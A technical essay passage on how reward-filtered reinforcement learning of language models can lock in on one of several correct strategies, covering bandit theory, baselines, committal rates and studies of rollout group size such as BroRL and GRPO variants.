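Suppose a model has only two strategies for the prompt "What is 48 × 25?". It uses splitting with probability $p$ and quartering with probability $1-p$. Each update uses a single rollout:

- if splitting succeeds, $p$ becomes $p+a(1-p)$;
- if quartering succeeds, $p$ becomes $p-ap$;
- if the rollout fails, nothing changes.

This is the *linear reward-inaction* rule, and $a$, between 0 and 1, is its step size. It is about the simplest form of reward-filtered self-imitation. An accepted sample moves the policy a fraction $a$ of the way toward always using the strategy that just succeeded, and a rejected sample has no effect. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) traces the rule to Norman's work in mathematical psychology and, independently, to Shapiro and Narendra's in engineering.

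*Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives the classical result that the rule always ends up choosing one action with probability 1. This is sometimes the wrong action, but a small enough $a$ makes the probability of that error arbitrarily small.

On average, the rule behaves well. If splitting succeeds with probability $s_1$ and quartering with probability $s_2$, the expected change in $p$ is

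$$p\,s_1\,a(1-p)-(1-p)\,s_2\,ap=a\,(s_1-s_2)\,p(1-p).$$

On average, the rule favours the more reliable strategy, and it favours neither when both are equally reliable. In this respect it resembles the natural policy gradient, which doesn't favour an output merely for being common. So if the policy drops one of two equally reliable strategies, the cause must be chance.

### Two strategies that always succeed

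Start at $p=0.5$ and let both strategies succeed every time. The expected change in $p$ is zero, so the average of $p$ over many training runs stays at 0.5 forever. Each single run, however, ends at 0 or 1. To see why, follow the quantity $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at an even split and 0 when only one strategy is left. After one update, its expected value is

$$p\,\big[p+a(1-p)\big](1-a)(1-p)+(1-p)\,(1-a)p\,\big[1-(1-a)p\big]=(1-a^2)\,p(1-p).$$

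It shrinks by the same factor at every update, so it goes to zero. If every run ends at 0 or 1 and the average is still 0.5, half of the runs must end on splitting and half on quartering.

This holds for any step size, although a smaller step delays the outcome. The expected value of $p(1-p)$ halves after 2.4 updates with $a=0.5$, 69 with $a=0.1$, and about 6,900 with $a=0.01$.

More generally, Lamberton and colleagues prove that when two arms are equally reliable and the step is constant, the chance of ending on an arm equals its starting probability. The same argument applies to the original example, where splitting, quartering and rounding up made up 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the correct rollouts. Training would end on splitting in half of all runs and on each of the others in a quarter. These probabilities come from the model's earlier preferences, but the method a particular run ends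 on depends on luck in sampling.

The policy may also settle before it has tried both strategies even once. Suppose that the first rollout uses splitting. Quartering's probability then drops from $0.5$ to $0.5(1-a)$, and each further success with splitting multiplies it by $1-a$ again. The chance that every rollout uses splitting is therefore

$$\prod_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(1-0.5\,(1-a)^t\big).$$

For $a=0.5$ this is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac78\cdots\approx0.289$. Quartering was equally likely to come first, so the chance that the policy never tries one of the two strategies is twice that, or about 58 per cent. For $a=0.1$ the chance is about 0.6 per cent. With the smaller step, the policy nearly always samples both strategies and is rewarded for both, but still ends up using only one.

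The infinite product stays above zero because the probability of quartering falls so fast that the expected number of future tries is finite. If it fell only like $1/t$, the expected number would be infinite and the policy would be certain to try quartering eventually. This distinction also separates algorithms that can lock in permanently from those that can't, as discussed below.

### When one strategy is better

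Now let one strategy succeed 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, again from an even start and with $a=0.5$. Failures change nothing, so only the sequence of successes matters. If the reliable strategy currently has probability $q$, the chance that the next success comes from the unreliable one is

$$\frac{0.4\,(1-q)}{0.4\,(1-q)+0.8\,q}=\frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

Each success of the unreliable strategy halves $q$, which goes from $1/2$ to $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on. The chance that all successes come from the unreliable strategy is

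$$\prod_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{1-2^{-j}}{1+2^{-j}}=\frac13\cdot\frac35\cdot\frac79\cdot\frac{15}{17}\cdots\approx0.12.$$

So the policy has at least a 12 per cent chance of locking in on a strategy that works half as often as the alternative. Solving the recursion numerically gives a total of about 20 per cent, because the policy can also lock in on the less reliable strategy after the more reliable one has succeeded a few times.

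A smaller step reduces this risk very quickly. Consider the quantity $e^{-cq}$ with $c=1.25/a$. It equals 1 if the policy ends on the unreliable strategy, and its expected value never rises from one update to the next, because for every $q$ between 0 and 1

$$0.8\,q\,\big(e^{-1.25(1-q)}-1\big)+0.4\,(1-q)\,\big(e^{1.25q}-1\big)\le 0.$$

Its starting value, $e^{-c/2}$, is therefore an upper limit on the chance of failure:

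$$P(\text{ends on the unreliable strategy})\le e^{-0.625/a}.$$

With $a=0.1$, that is less than 0.2 per cent, and with $a=0.01$ it is negligible. But a smaller $a$ also slows learning. On average, the policy needs roughly 115 rollouts to reach 99 per cent use of the reliable strategy with $a=0.1$, and roughly 1,150 with $a=0.01$.

No constant step removes the risk. Lamberton and colleagues show that if the better arm starts with probability $x$ and the worse one succeeds at rate $s$, the chance of failure is at least $(1-x)^{1/(sa)}$, which is tiny for small $a$ but never zero. In *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates*, Oyarzun and Ruf (2012) go further, arguing that the learner may never pick the better arm at all, even though the worse one keeps failing some of the time. They divide the updates into blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider runs in which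 the worse arm succeeds at least once in every block. The better arm's probability then shrinks geometrically from block to block while the blocks lengthen only by one, so with positive probability the learner never picks it. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a similar failure in a learner that always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward. A few unlucky draws can make the best arm look poor, and the learner then collects no more data to correct the estimate.

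Steps that shrink over time can remove the risk. Lamberton and colleagues prove that with a step of $1/(n+1)$ at update $n$, the rule always ends on the better of two unequal arms. A step of $C/(n+C)$ is also safe if $C$ is at most $1/s$, which is 2.5 in the example, but above that limit the rule can fail. *How fast is the bandit?* finds that, for the same family of steps, a larger $C$ speeds up convergence until $C$ is so large that the algorithm can fail.

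When strategies are equally good, shrinking the steps can keep any of them from being eliminated, but early luck still has a permanent effect. The standard example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one black ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same colour. This is linear reward-inaction with two strategies that always succeed and a step of $1/(n+2)$ on the $n$th draw. Neither colour disappears, and the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first draws have a large influence on that value because the urn contains few balls at that point.

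### How a baseline changes what gets reinforced

Linear reward-inaction never directly discourages an action. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) studies a related rule for graded rewards, which multiplies the step by the reward. If all rewards are positive, even the worst action gains probability whenever the learner picks it. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can prevent this.

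Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, investigated how much the choice of baseline matters. The usual reason for having one is to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. They found that two baselines with identical variance can still lead to different final policies. Most of their analysis concerns the natural policy gradient with softmax scores, where drawing action $i$ changes its score by

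$$\alpha\,\frac{r_i-b}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $r_i$ the reward, $b$ the baseline and $\pi_i$ the probability of the action. A low baseline makes $r_i-b$ positive for most actions, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did. A high baseline makes $r_i-b$ negative for most actions, so the learner shifts toward other actions. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour *committal* and the second *non-committal*.

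Chung and colleagues' simplest test had two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Subtracting this baseline turns the rewards into 2 and 1, so drawing the worthless arm made that arm more likely to be drawn again. They ran 100 training runs of 200 updates at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the wrong arm was 5 per cent at the smallest step size, 14 per cent at the middle one and 22 per cent at the largest. Larger steps also made the runs settle sooner. They prove that with any negative baseline and any constant step size, there is a positive probability that a run locks in permanently on the worthless arm. A constant baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem in this test, because drawing either arm then makes the better one more likely.

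In the three-arm example, the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts out uniform. The lowest-variance baseline starts at about 0.57, below the second-best reward, so every draw of the second-best arm raises that arm's probability. As the arm becomes more common, this baseline falls toward 0.5, so each draw continues to reinforce the arm. With positive probability, the policy draws it forever. Any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 has larger variance but leads to the best arm with probability 1. With such a baseline, only the best arm becomes more likely when drawn.

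Chung and colleagues also simulated this bandit with the best arm starting at a probability under 1 per cent, running 40 trajectories per baseline. Many trajectories went to the wrong arm when the baseline was 0.5 below the lowest-variance value, some did at that value, and none did when it was 0.5 above. Using the policy's average reward as the baseline also led to the best arm, but slowly. From a uniform start, the lowest-variance baseline did very well in practice, although it provably can fail. Small step sizes weakened all these effects.

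Chung and colleagues also trained an agent in a grid of four rooms to check whether the pattern extends beyond bandits. Two rooms next to the starting room held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room held a goal worth 1. With the natural gradient, low baselines made policies lose entropy faster and get stuck on inferior behaviour. At the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. High baselines kept more entropy and earned more reward, but the policies did not fully converge to the best route. With the ordinary policy gradient, baselines equally far above and below the lowest-variance value gave similar results. The researchers say they do not fully understand why the two gradients differ.

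The 0/1 filter corresponds to a baseline of zero. It gives no weight to an arm that always earns 0, so it avoids the failure in the two-arm test. But it is committal toward every strategy that sometimes succeeds. Under the filter, rollouts from the strategies that succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time get average weights of +0.8 and +0.4. A baseline of 0.6 would change these to +0.2 and −0.2, so using the less reliable strategy would, on average, make that strategy less likely. This is one reason to train on negative samples too. If both strategies always succeed, no baseline can distinguish them, because their rewards are the same.

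### Speed against certainty

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned the idea of committal behaviour into a number that can be calculated for an algorithm. Imagine that the learner draws the same action $a$ at every update, and see how fast the probability left for all other actions, $1-\pi_t(a)$, disappears. The *committal rate* is the largest power of $t$ with which it shrinks:

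$$\kappa(a)=\sup\big\{\alpha\ge0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)]<\infty\big\}.$$

The committal rate is 2 if the remaining probability falls like $1/t^2$, and infinite if it falls exponentially. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

To see where the threshold comes from, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of drawing any other action after $t$ uninterrupted draws of the worse one. The run never ends with probability $\prod_t(1-\varepsilon_t)$, which is positive exactly when $\sum_t \varepsilon_t$ is finite. The sum of $1/t^{\alpha}$ is finite for $\alpha>1$ and infinite for $\alpha=1$. So an algorithm with a committal rate above 1 can keep drawing a bad action forever, whereas one whose $\varepsilon_t$ falls like $1/t$ must eventually draw something else.

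| Update rule | Probability left for other actions after $t$ draws of one action | Committal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward-inaction, on an action that always succeeds | Proportional to $(1-a)^t$ | Infinite |
| Natural policy gradient, no baseline, positive reward | Exponentially small | Infinite |
| Ordinary softmax policy gradient, no baseline, positive reward | Roughly proportional to $1/t$ | 1 |

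The ordinary softmax gradient is slower because its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. With two actions, drawing the favoured one raises its score by $\eta r\varepsilon$ and lowers the other score by the same amount, where $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ the reward. The log-odds therefore change by $2\eta r\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ this gives

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\approx-2\eta r\,\varepsilon^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\varepsilon_t\approx\frac{1}{2\eta r\,t}.$$

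The natural gradient divides by the action's probability instead of multiplying by $\varepsilon$, so its steps don't shrink.

Mei and colleagues then prove that an algorithm can reach the best action with probability 1 or have a positive chance of converging to a single action faster than at a rate of $1/t$, but not both. The theorem applies to algorithms that commit to the best action at the same rate as to at least one worse action. It also assumes that drawing the best action every time gives that action at least as much probability as any other history would. The trade-off arises because fast convergence to the best action requires a high committal rate for it, and without outside information about which action is best, the algorithm commits just as fast to a worse one that it happens to draw repeatedly. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards avoids the trade-off, but choosing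 it requires knowing roughly what the best reward is.

A larger batch doesn't remove the trade-off, provided that its size stays fixed. If each update uses $B$ draws, the chance that all of them are the same action is $(1-\varepsilon_t)^B$, and the chance that this continues forever is

$$\prod_t(1-\varepsilon_t)^B=\Big(\prod_t(1-\varepsilon_t)\Big)^{B}.$$

A positive number raised to the power $B$ is still positive, but it can be very small. We can therefore infer little from the theorem alone about how often lock-in happens with the batches developers use.

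This theory may also explain why reinforcement learning can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization) build on the natural policy gradient, and Mei and colleagues conclude that needing several seeds is unavoidable with such fast methods. They show that running independent copies and keeping the best makes the chance of overall failure fall exponentially with the number of copies. Their theorems don't directly cover PPO, because the analysis leaves out its clipping, and they list the effect of such techniques as an open question.

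### How much of this applies to language models?

A pure 0/1 filter can lock in only outputs that pass the verifier at least sometimes, though these include correct answers with flawed reasoning. In the two-armed version of linear reward-inaction, for example, if one arm never succeeds, the other arm's probability can only rise.

Permanent lock-in also depends on the update rule. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary softmax policy gradient converges to the better of two arms if the step size shrinks suitably. Mei and colleagues prove convergence for any finite number of arms with fixed rewards. These proofs are less reassuring about a training run of realistic length than about the very long run. If the probability of drawing the better arm is $1/t$ after $t$ uninterrupted draws of the worse one, the chance that the learner still doesn't try it between update 1,000 and update 10,000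 is 1,000/10,000, or 10 per cent. In Chung and colleagues' simulations with the ordinary gradient and a low baseline, some runs had not reached the best arm by the end of training.

Mei and colleagues assume that each action's reward is positive and never varies, so their trade-off doesn't directly cover a strategy that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The results on linear reward-inaction do cover such strategies, but they apply only to that learning rule.

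A language model differs from these bandits in two ways that could strengthen or weaken lock-in. First, its strategies and prompts share parameters, so training on many prompts at once could average out the luck on any single one. It could also spread an accidental preference, if a few early successes with splitting make the model more likely to split numbers on other prompts too. Second, a model gets better at a strategy with practice, so one that was only lucky at first could become the more reliable one, which can't happen in a bandit with fixed success rates.

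For language models, we can therefore only infer what happens from the simpler models. If a correct strategy becomes rare by chance under repeated filtering, the reward does not restore it as long as the remaining strategies work equally well. Large updates based on few accepted samples should make such chance losses more common. A strategy that wins isn't necessarily better than one that disappears, although strategies that are more reliable or were more common at the start are more likely to win.

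The bandit results also suggest that luck can be told from existing preference by training several copies of the same model on the same prompts, changing only the random seed used for sampling. If sampling luck decides the outcome, the copies should end up favouring different strategies. If they all favour the same one, the more likely causes are the starting model's preferences, a real difference in reliability, or the reward. A strong starting preference can look like a real advantage in this test. For example, if two equally reliable strategies start with probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent, linear reward-inaction would end on the more common one in 19 runs out of 20.

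## Why do small batches and rare rewards make lock-in more likely?

In the bandit models, a policy could settle on whichever strategy happened to succeed first, and large updates based on few successes made this more likely. The same can happen in a language model even though an update usually draws on thousands of rollouts, because those rollouts are spread across hundreds of prompts and most of them may fail. When a hard prompt has several correct solutions, the update often favours one because it appeared in the only accepted sample.

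### How few rollouts inform an update

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $s$ and the loop draws $n$ rollouts. The chance of no accepted sample is $(1-s)^n$, and the chance of exactly one is $n\,s\,(1-s)^{n-1}$. With 8 rollouts and a success rate of 5 per cent, 66 per cent of prompts yield no accepted sample and 28 per cent yield exactly one. Of the prompts that yield any, 83 per cent yield exactly one. The table gives the same figures for other success rates, also with 8 rollouts.

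| Success rate | Prompts that yield nothing | Of the rest, prompts with exactly one accepted sample | Average accepted samples per prompt that yields any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 97% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 66% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 17% | 40% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 2% | 9% | 3.3 |

A batch of 512 prompts contains 4,096 rollouts, or eight per prompt. At a success rate of 5 per cent, about 205 rollouts pass the filter. They come from about 172 prompts, and 143 of those prompts contribute only one solution.

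Real batches mix easy and hard prompts, but many rollouts are still wasted. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used 512 mathematics prompts per step with 8 rollouts each. Under GRPO, about 30 per cent of the prompts had no correct rollout, and this share stayed about the same throughout training.

To see what a single accepted sample does, suppose that a prompt has two equally good solutions, A and B, each with a probability of 2.5 per cent and its own softmax score. The loop averages over the prompt's $m$ accepted samples, of which $m_A$ use A and $m_B$ use B. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the logarithm of the ratio of A to B by

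$$\eta\,\frac{m_A-m_B}{m}.$$

The average change in the log ratio is zero, and its standard deviation is $\eta/\sqrt m$. With one accepted sample, the log ratio always moves up or down by the full $\eta$. For $\eta=1$, a single update makes one solution 2.7 times as likely as the other, and which one is random. With 16 accepted samples, a typical change would leave the ratio at about 1.3. Failed rollouts don't affect this noise, so sampling 8 rollouts is little better than sampling one if only one of them succeeds.

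GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of rollouts that are all correct or all wrong. For a prompt with success rate $s$ and $n$ rollouts, this happens with probability $s^n+(1-s)^n$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 150 training steps on 6,000 prompts with realistic success rates, using 8 rollouts and a separate one-parameter policy for each prompt. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has replaced the groups without a signal, learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Replacing these groups fills the batch with prompts that give a signal, but a hard prompt among them will usually still have just one success.

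GRPO adds to the problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one of eight rollouts succeeds, it gets a weight of 2.65, about twice the 1.29 that each correct rollout gets when three succeed. A correct rollout therefore gets the most weight when the group contains the least evidence about alternatives.

### What happens to correct solutions that the model doesn't sample

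A solution with probability $p$ is missing from a group of $n$ rollouts with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.001$, this probability is 98 per cent with 16 rollouts and still 60 per cent with 512. A 95 per cent chance of seeing the solution at least once requires about 3,000 rollouts.

On average, small groups don't put such a solution at a disadvantage. It is absent from most groups of 16, but when it does appear, it makes up 1/16 of the rollouts, more than 60 times its probability, which exactly offsets its absence from the others. In any single update, however, most rare solutions get no reinforcement and a few get far too much. These errors could average out over many updates if the model stayed the same, but each update changes what it samples next.

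When a correct solution is not sampled, the update works against it, as it did with rounding up in the softmax example. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect: if the sampled output has a positive advantage $\hat A$, its score rises, and the score of every other output, correct or not, falls in proportion to its probability. The update uses only the sampled output's reward, so it treats an unsampled correct solution like an unsampled mistake.

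Yao and colleagues add that the probabilities of all the other outputs fall too. This is usually true but not guaranteed, because probabilities also depend on how far the other scores fall. Return to A and B at 2.5 per cent each, and let the model sample A once with $\eta\hat A=1$. If the failures are 95 different outputs with 1 per cent each, A rises to 6.4 per cent and B drops slightly, to 2.4. If all the failures are one output with 95 per cent, that output's score falls so far that B rises to 5.3 per cent, while A rises to 14.5. For small steps, B loses probability whenever

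$$\pi(A)+\pi(B)>\sum_j\pi(j)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the average probability of a sampled output. Rewarding an output more common than this average therefore lowers the probability of every unsampled output. In both versions of the example, A ends up 2.7 times as likely as B.

Yao and colleagues argue that a rare solution can recover later, once the common ones are close to saturation and no longer gain much. But in their account, the rare solution earns a higher reward. If all the solutions earn 1, the reward doesn't push the model back toward the rare one.

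### BroRL's theorem

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, split the effect of one update into the parts due to sampled and unsampled outputs, in order to show why more rollouts per prompt help. Their model treats an answer as a single token. The learner draws $N$ tokens, and each sampled token has a reward of $R_c\ge 0$ if it is correct and $R_w\le 0$ if it is wrong. Unsampled tokens get zero. The theorem uses these quantities:

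- $Q_{\text{pos}}$ and $Q_{\text{neg}}$ are the total probabilities of all correct and all incorrect tokens.
- $A_2$ and $B_2$ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct tokens and the sampled incorrect tokens.
- $U_{\text{pos},2}$ and $U_{\text{neg},2}$ are the corresponding sums for unsampled tokens.
- $S_R$ is $R_c$ times the total probability of the sampled correct tokens, plus $R_w$ times that of the sampled incorrect ones.

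For a small step of size $\eta$, the total probability of correct tokens changes by

$$\Delta Q_{\text{pos}}=\frac{\eta}{N}\,\big(T_1+T_2+T_3\big),$$

where the three terms are

$$T_1=A_2\,Q_{\text{neg}}\,(R_c-S_R),$$

$$T_2=B_2\,Q_{\text{pos}}\,(S_R-R_w),$$

$$T_3=S_R\,\big(U_{\text{neg},2}\,Q_{\text{pos}}-U_{\text{pos},2}\,Q_{\text{neg}}\big).$$

The first two terms are never negative. The first is the gain from raising the probability of the sampled correct tokens. It is larger when those tokens are common and when incorrect tokens hold a lot of probability that can be taken over. The second is the gain from lowering the probability of the sampled incorrect tokens, since part of that probability passes to the correct ones.

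The third term covers the unsampled tokens and can have either sign. If $S_R$ is positive, the update lowers the scores of all unsampled tokens, which helps if they are mostly wrong and hurts if a common correct token went unsampled. If $S_R$ is negative, the update raises their scores and the effects reverse. With a 0/1 reward, $S_R$ can't be negative, so a pure filter can lower unsampled tokens' scores but never raise them.

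We can check this on 48 × 25, where splitting had a probability of 0.20, quartering and rounding up 0.10 each, and slips 0.60. Suppose the group contains splitting, quartering and slips, but not rounding up. With a 0/1 reward, $S_R$ is 0.3 and the three terms in the bracket are 0.021, 0.043 and −0.002, so the missed solution hardly affects the total. With rewards of +1 and −1, $S_R$ is −0.3 and the third term becomes slightly positive.

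In an unlucky draw, the third term can outweigh the others. Suppose one correct token has a probability of 0.5, another has 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 is spread over 40 wrong tokens. If the only rollout samples the second correct token, an update with a 0/1 reward lowers the total probability of a correct answer, because it takes more probability from the first correct token than it adds to the second.

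More rollouts make such accidents less likely, because a token with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ on average to the unsampled sums, and this shrinks as the number of rollouts $N$ grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that with enough rollouts, the total probability of correct tokens increases.

The guarantee covers only that total. When every token has been sampled, each score changes in proportion to $p_j(R_j-S_R)$. This is the ordinary policy gradient, which favours common correct outputs even with unlimited samples. It can also lower the probability of a rare correct output. Suppose two correct outputs, A and B, have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.01, and the rest is spread over 59 wrong outputs. One step of size 1 along the exact expected gradient raises the total probability of correct outputs from 0.41 to 0.47 but lowers B's from 0.0100 to 0.0091.

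### The simulation and the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment

Liu and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated policy with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. They trained it with a group baseline for 1,000 steps, using 4, 8, 16, 512 or 51,200 rollouts per step. With larger groups, the total probability of correct tokens rose faster, and a larger share of those tokens gained probability. Some correct tokens lost probability when groups were small, but none did at the largest size.

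Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that ample sampling lets a model learn without forgetting. But their setup gave the correct tokens equal starting scores, with an option to fix one anchor token higher. The simulation therefore tests the effect of luck in sampling but hardly tests the tendency of common solutions to pull ahead of rare ones, which caused B's loss in the example above.

The experiment on a real model started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per prompt and had stopped improving. Training then continued in two separate runs on the same 64 graphics processors. One run kept the old recipe, ProRL, with 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts. The other, BroRL, used 512 rollouts for each of 128 prompts. The scores are average pass@1 percentages on benchmarks for mathematics, programming and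 a mixed collection of reasoning puzzles.

| Training | Extra steps | Rollouts generated (millions) | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts | 225 | 4.4 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 rollouts | 535 | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts | 107 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
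| 512 rollouts | 191 | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 512 rollouts, the model passed the final scores of the other run in less time and kept improving. Part of the time saved came from hardware, since generating many answers to the same prompt was about twice as fast per rollout. The larger groups were also less often all correct or all wrong, so 62 per cent of the samples were useful for training, up from 41 per cent.

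The gains are small, though. At about 140 hours, the two runs differed in pass@1 by 0.0033, a third of a percentage point, on more than 10,000 test problems. Liu and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, but their test treats the problems as the sample, so it doesn't measure how much two training runs would differ by chance. The comparison also changed several things at once: BroRL used a quarter as many prompts per step, eight times as many rollouts in total, and a higher learning rate to match. Liu and colleagues tested only these two group sizes on the real model and acknowledge that sizes in between need testing.

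The experiment is evidence that larger groups can restart stalled training, but we can't tell from it whether they did so by preserving rare solutions. The main gap for lock-in is that pass@1 doesn't measure whether a model still has several ways to solve a problem.

### More rollouts per prompt or more prompts per batch?

A developer can enlarge a batch by adding rollouts or by adding prompts, and these have different effects on noise. For a skill that all prompts share, such as careful arithmetic, the variance of the gradient estimate with $P$ prompts and $n$ rollouts each is

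$$\frac1P\Big(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}\Big),$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between prompts and $V_{\text{within}}$ the variance between rollouts for the same prompt. Adding prompts reduces both parts, while adding rollouts reduces only the second. But for a solution that works on only one prompt, the rollouts for other prompts provide no evidence, so only $n$ matters.

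In a batch of 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, a strategy that has a probability of 0.001 on every prompt will appear about eight times, and the model can apply what it learns from those successes to all prompts. A solution with the same probability that works for only one prompt will be missing from 98 per cent of batches, even if another thousand prompts are added.

*Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) fits this distinction well. It increased the number of prompts per update from the usual 128 to 3,072, which gave a more accurate gradient for typical behaviour. Pass@1 improved for all the models tested, but pass@128, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, fell for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. This drop could also come from the gradient's bias towards common solutions, which a less noisy update follows more closely, so the result doesn't isolate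 the role of sampling luck.

The broadest comparison is *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which used about 120,000 processor-hours to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each budget of total rollouts, it looked for the best division among prompts per batch, rollouts per prompt and update steps. The best number of rollouts per prompt increased with the budget and then levelled off. In one series, 512 rollouts per prompt outperformed larger values up to 2,048. The number of prompts per batch mainly affected stability and, within a moderate range, had little effect on performance.

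Cheng and colleagues found that more rollouts helped in different ways on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, which the starting model solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time, they mainly improved worst@k, a measure that requires all $k$ attempts to succeed. On hard problems, with success rates of at most 6.25 per cent, they improved best@k, which requires only one success. The improvement on hard problems is what one would expect if large groups find rare solutions that small groups miss.

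In their runs, entropy also collapsed too early on easy problems, where successes were plentiful, which complicates the idea that rare rewards are the main danger. They added an entropy bonus and a KL penalty to prevent this collapse, but on hard problems the same additions made training unstable, sometimes with entropy rising sharply. Sparse rewards make the choice between solutions noisier, though the policy can concentrate faster when rewards are plentiful.

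Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) began *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* with a setup very close to reward-filtered self-imitation: 32 prompts per update, one rollout per prompt, and the raw 0/1 reward without a baseline. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Test accuracy rose by 0 to 60 percentage points, so even this minimal setup often worked. They then added GRPO's advantage and varied the batch.

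| Change | Effect on test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 64 rollouts per prompt, with 32 prompts | +4 to +17 |
| From 32 to 128 prompts, with 8 rollouts each | −2 to +5 |
| From 256 prompts × 1 rollout to 32 prompts × 8 rollouts | +1 to +16 |

The first row multiplies the number of rollouts by 64 and the second by only four, so comparing them isn't fair. The third row keeps the total at 256 rollouts, and the best split, or close to it, was 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each.

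The reason extra rollouts helped is less clear. Xie and colleagues also tried training on one new rollout per prompt, using seven stored ones only to calculate the advantage. This worked as well as training on eight new rollouts, which suggests the benefit comes from a better baseline and not from finding more solutions. But in an earlier test, they drew eight new rollouts and trained on only one. With the Qwen model on GSM8K, that reached an accuracy of 0.48, compared with 0.56 when they trained on all eight. The two results are hard to reconcile, and neither includes a measure of diversity.

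Smaller comparisons suggest that the benefit of larger groups of rollouts depends on the model. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), going from 4 to 16 rollouts helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but brought diminishing returns for 4- and 7-billion-parameter models. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that larger groups make updates steadier but require more computation, and suggests a stronger KL penalty as a partial substitute.

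### Are larger groups enough?

In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use BroRL's formula to argue that more rollouts help much less with rare solutions. A solution with a probability of 0.1 contributes 0.0019 to the unsampled sum with 16 rollouts and practically nothing with 512. For a solution with a probability of 0.001, the same increase in rollouts reduces the contribution by only 39 per cent. Such a solution takes an average of $1/p$, or 1,000, rollouts to first appear, and most of those rollouts repeat what the model already does often.

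The formula also shows why both sides can be right. It squares the probabilities, so the solution at 0.001 contributes at most a millionth to the sum. Missing that solution leaves it unrewarded but barely slows the growth of the *total* probability of correct answers, which is what Liu and colleagues set out to guarantee.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged pass@1 over five mathematics benchmarks. The starting model scored 0.402. Training with groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 rollouts raised this to 0.454, 0.470, 0.487 and 0.451, respectively. Their own method, which gives each rollout a hint about which strategy to try, reached 0.489 with only 8 rollouts. The drop at 64 conflicts with the steady gains in BroRL, but it may be partly chance, because Lee and colleagues list a single random seed and generated rollouts for only one prompt at a time. The hint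 result is more informative because it suggests that a few deliberately varied rollouts can replace many similar ones.

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) raise a different challenge in *Predictable GRPO*. They conclude that group size affects the noise in training but not its average course. They describe the policy by one number, its expected reward, and derive an equation for how that number approaches its final value. In their theory, the group size $G$ affects only the random fluctuations, whose variance is proportional to $1/G$. In tests on three models with groups of 4 and 16 rollouts, the average reward curves were nearly the same. But the spread of rewards within groups depended on $G$ in a way the theory didn't explain.

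This is good evidence that a larger group alone won't raise the reward much, at least between 4 and 16 rollouts. It is weak evidence about lock-in, because the equation can't distinguish a policy that mixes two perfect strategies from one that uses only one of them. In the bandit models, the noise that Ghosh and colleagues separate from the average course determined which strategy a run ended on.

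## How do errors carry over from one round to the next?

Each round samples from the policy that the previous round produced, so a strategy that became more common by chance starts the next round with a higher probability. A simple model shows how fast these errors build up. In this model, each round draws $N$ accepted samples and refits the policy to them completely.

### Repeated rounds as resampling

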